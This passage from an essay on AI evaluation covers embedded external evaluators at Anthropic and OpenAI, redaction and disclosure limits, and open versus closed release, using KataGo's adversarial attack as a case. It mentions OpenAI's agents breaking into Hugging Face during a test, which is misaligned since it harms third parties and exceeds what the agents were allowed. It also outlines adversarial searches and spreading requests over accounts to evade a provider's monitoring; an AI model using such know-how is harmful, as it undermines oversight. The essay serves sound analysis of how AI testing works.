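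A company's bug bounty gives testers permission, a contact and some money, but the company still decides what counts as a flaw and whether testers may disclose it. Testers also see little more than a customer would, so they can show that a safeguard fails, but not why it fails or whether an unreleased model has the same fault.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving a few outside organisations much closer access. Both had promised this in September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

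Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had started to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish.

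OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will look for signs that models work against their developers' intentions, and METR will examine the company's largest training run of one kind. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study the inside of the models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some of what it learns.

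These evaluators have access that no customer has. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will see the models' unedited reasoning, many records of earlier tests and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. METR can compare copies of a model saved at different stages of training. An outsider can do this with KataGo's archive but not with a service that offers only the latest version.

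Outside evaluators at OpenAI still have much narrower access than employees. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its arrangement is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance.

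Talking to a system's developers can lead evaluators to problems they would not have thought to test. For example, KataGo's developer, David Wu, knew about its trouble with loops well before the researchers did, and talking to him might have saved them months. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

Time is another limit. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. Training the cyclic adversary would have taken about 22 days on 100 of the V100 processors the researchers used as their yardstick:

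2,223 GPU-days / 100 = 22 days

One such run would fit into six weeks, but a second search after a repair probably would not. KataGo's history shows that this second search is the more informative test. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

### Who chooses the evaluators and who can edit them

The companies choose their own evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes experts who see this as a threat to the evaluators' independence, since an organisation that publishes harsh findings may not be invited back. Funding can add to the pressure. Anthropic pays Accenture, although Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs.

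The published terms differ in how much a company can keep out of a report:

| Evaluator | Who chooses | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything and whether the findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI chose Apollo | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the removals affect the conclusions |
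| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves each member of its team | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal models | What access OpenAI refused and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

Apollo also needs OpenAI to confirm anything it learns from talking to employees, unless it can establish the fact independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

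A company may also ask an evaluator to delay publishing a finding. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles give developers time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it. This is ordinary coordinated disclosure when the problem is a flaw that attackers could use. A delay is harder to justify when the evaluator finds that a company's safety tests are poor, because publishing that would rarely help an attacker.

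The restriction on internal models matters more. If Transluce found a serious flaw in a model that OpenAI used only internally, it could tell the company and send its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it could not tell the public unless it found the same flaw in a released model. Yet a model can do harm before its release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test.

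### A report that outsiders cannot check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report under the Anthropic arrangement, discloses that the company used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did not block METR's findings, and the French technology site Clubic had emphasised that it could not (Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*).

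The report is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not about a flaw. METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. METR could publish these conclusions freely, but it had to leave out important kinds of evidence, which it listed.

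A British parliamentary committee asked for the full version. On 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

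Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping some of this evidence from the public, since publishing it could speed up the development that METR was assessing. It has a weaker case for withholding the document from a parliamentary committee that offers to keep it confidential. A second group of evaluators with access to the same evidence could check the conclusions without revealing anything to competitors.

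If an embedded evaluator reported a flaw, the test cases would be the equivalent of METR's missing evidence. When the KataGo researchers reported that their adversary won 97% of its games, anyone could replay the games or run the program. An embedded evaluator might report that an attack succeeded in 40% of trials before a repair and 2% afterwards, but with the prompts removed. Readers would then have to trust both the evaluator and the company's account of what it had removed and why.

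Apollo's right to describe the limits on its access helps readers decide how much to trust a reassuring result, because they will know that it could not look everywhere. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to this essential. The right had already proved useful by 4 December, less than three weeks into the pilot, when EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Nightingale's concerns that the limits Apollo had described could prevent it from reaching a definite answer.

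### Open and closed side by side

The table compares a system that anyone can download with one that people can use only through its owner's service.

| | Open release | Closed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who may search for flaws | Anyone with the skill and the computing power | Customers within the terms of use, plus people the owner invites |
| Who learns of the search | Nobody, unless the searcher tells them | The owner, if it notices the requests in its records |
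| Who can verify a fix | Anyone, by testing the old and new versions | The owner and its evaluators; customers can only test the current service |
| How fast a fix reaches users | Whenever each user installs it | As soon as the owner updates its servers |
| Whether the old version survives | Yes, in copies nobody can recall | Only if the owner keeps it |

The last two rows favour closed systems. The owner of a closed system can change what every customer uses in minutes, or switch the system off while working on a repair. OpenAI pointed out that after releasing its open-weight models, it could not add safeguards to downloaded copies or withdraw access to them.

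Delivering a repair faster does not make it more effective. If KataGo had been a closed service, Wu could have given every user the May 2023 network at once, but a retrained adversary would still have beaten it in 47% of games. Users would have had no old networks to compare it with, and outsiders would have found it much harder to train the adversary that showed the repair was incomplete.

### Did many eyes find KataGo's flaw?

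The Go program KataGo had been public since February 2019, and thousands of players studied with it, but nobody published a way to exploit its trouble with loops until November 2022. That delay fits poorly with the claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", a line from the 1990s by the programmer Eric Raymond that supporters of open-source software often quote.

Raymond's argument works best when each new person looks somewhere different. Go players mostly looked at ordinary games, in which large loops of doubtful safety are rare. If one game in a thousand contains such a loop, someone who reviews 500 games has this chance of seeing at least one:

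1 − 0.999^500 = 39%

Wu's estimate was lower than one in a thousand, so the true figure is probably lower too. With thousands of users, many people must still have seen a loop, but seeing KataGo misjudge one position gave them no reason to suspect that an opponent could create such positions in almost every game.

A few people with the right method and enough computing power can find more weaknesses than a large number of casual users. A dedicated search of KataGo, which is openly released, found an exploit that its users had missed. DeepMind's researchers also described an exploit in their own closed network, AlphaZero, in 2020, before anyone had published one for KataGo.

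Openness did help Wang and colleagues' dedicated team get started, because they did not need an invitation from a system's owner. So many people doubted they would find anything that an owner might easily have refused to spend staff time on the project.

KataGo's many users were more useful once the weakness was public, when players tried the attack on other engines and found further kinds of loop. They were good at this because each could try something slightly different. AlphaZero had no such group of users to study its weakness, and six years later outsiders still cannot say exactly what it was.

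### Searching a copy unseen

An attacker can use an open release just as a researcher can, and the developer will not see either of them. Someone could have found the pass attack at home and used it for months before anyone understood why KataGo was losing. The owner of a closed service at least has a chance to notice such an attack.

A provider is more likely to notice an attack that takes many requests. Billions of requests from one customer would stand out, but the $200 of queries that recovered training data from ChatGPT would be easy to overlook among the requests of millions of users. An attacker can also spread requests over many accounts. Records of requests therefore protect better against a long, expensive search for a weakness than against a cheap attack that someone already understands.

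Attackers can also do the most demanding part, the search for weaknesses, in private on an open system and then use what they learn against a closed one. The owner of FineArt, for example, would have had little to notice before the first player won with the cyclic attack.

Defenders of open release argue that keeping one system closed gives limited protection if similar systems are public. This argument is sound but incomplete, because it also counts against releasing the first open system of a new kind, which would give attackers something to practise on. Once several similar systems are public, the owner of a closed one has more reason to test it against every attack that outsiders publish.

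Attacks on one system do not always work on others. The adversary trained against KataGo rarely beat other engines without further training, and the attack on ChatGPT failed on the other commercial models in the study.

The risk of attackers searching for flaws unseen also depends on what they could do with the flaws they find. A hidden flaw in a model that controls a company's email could expose thousands of customers before the company knew about it. For a system like that, the owner's ability to spot an attack and stop it the same day is valuable, provided that outsiders can still test the system and report what they find.
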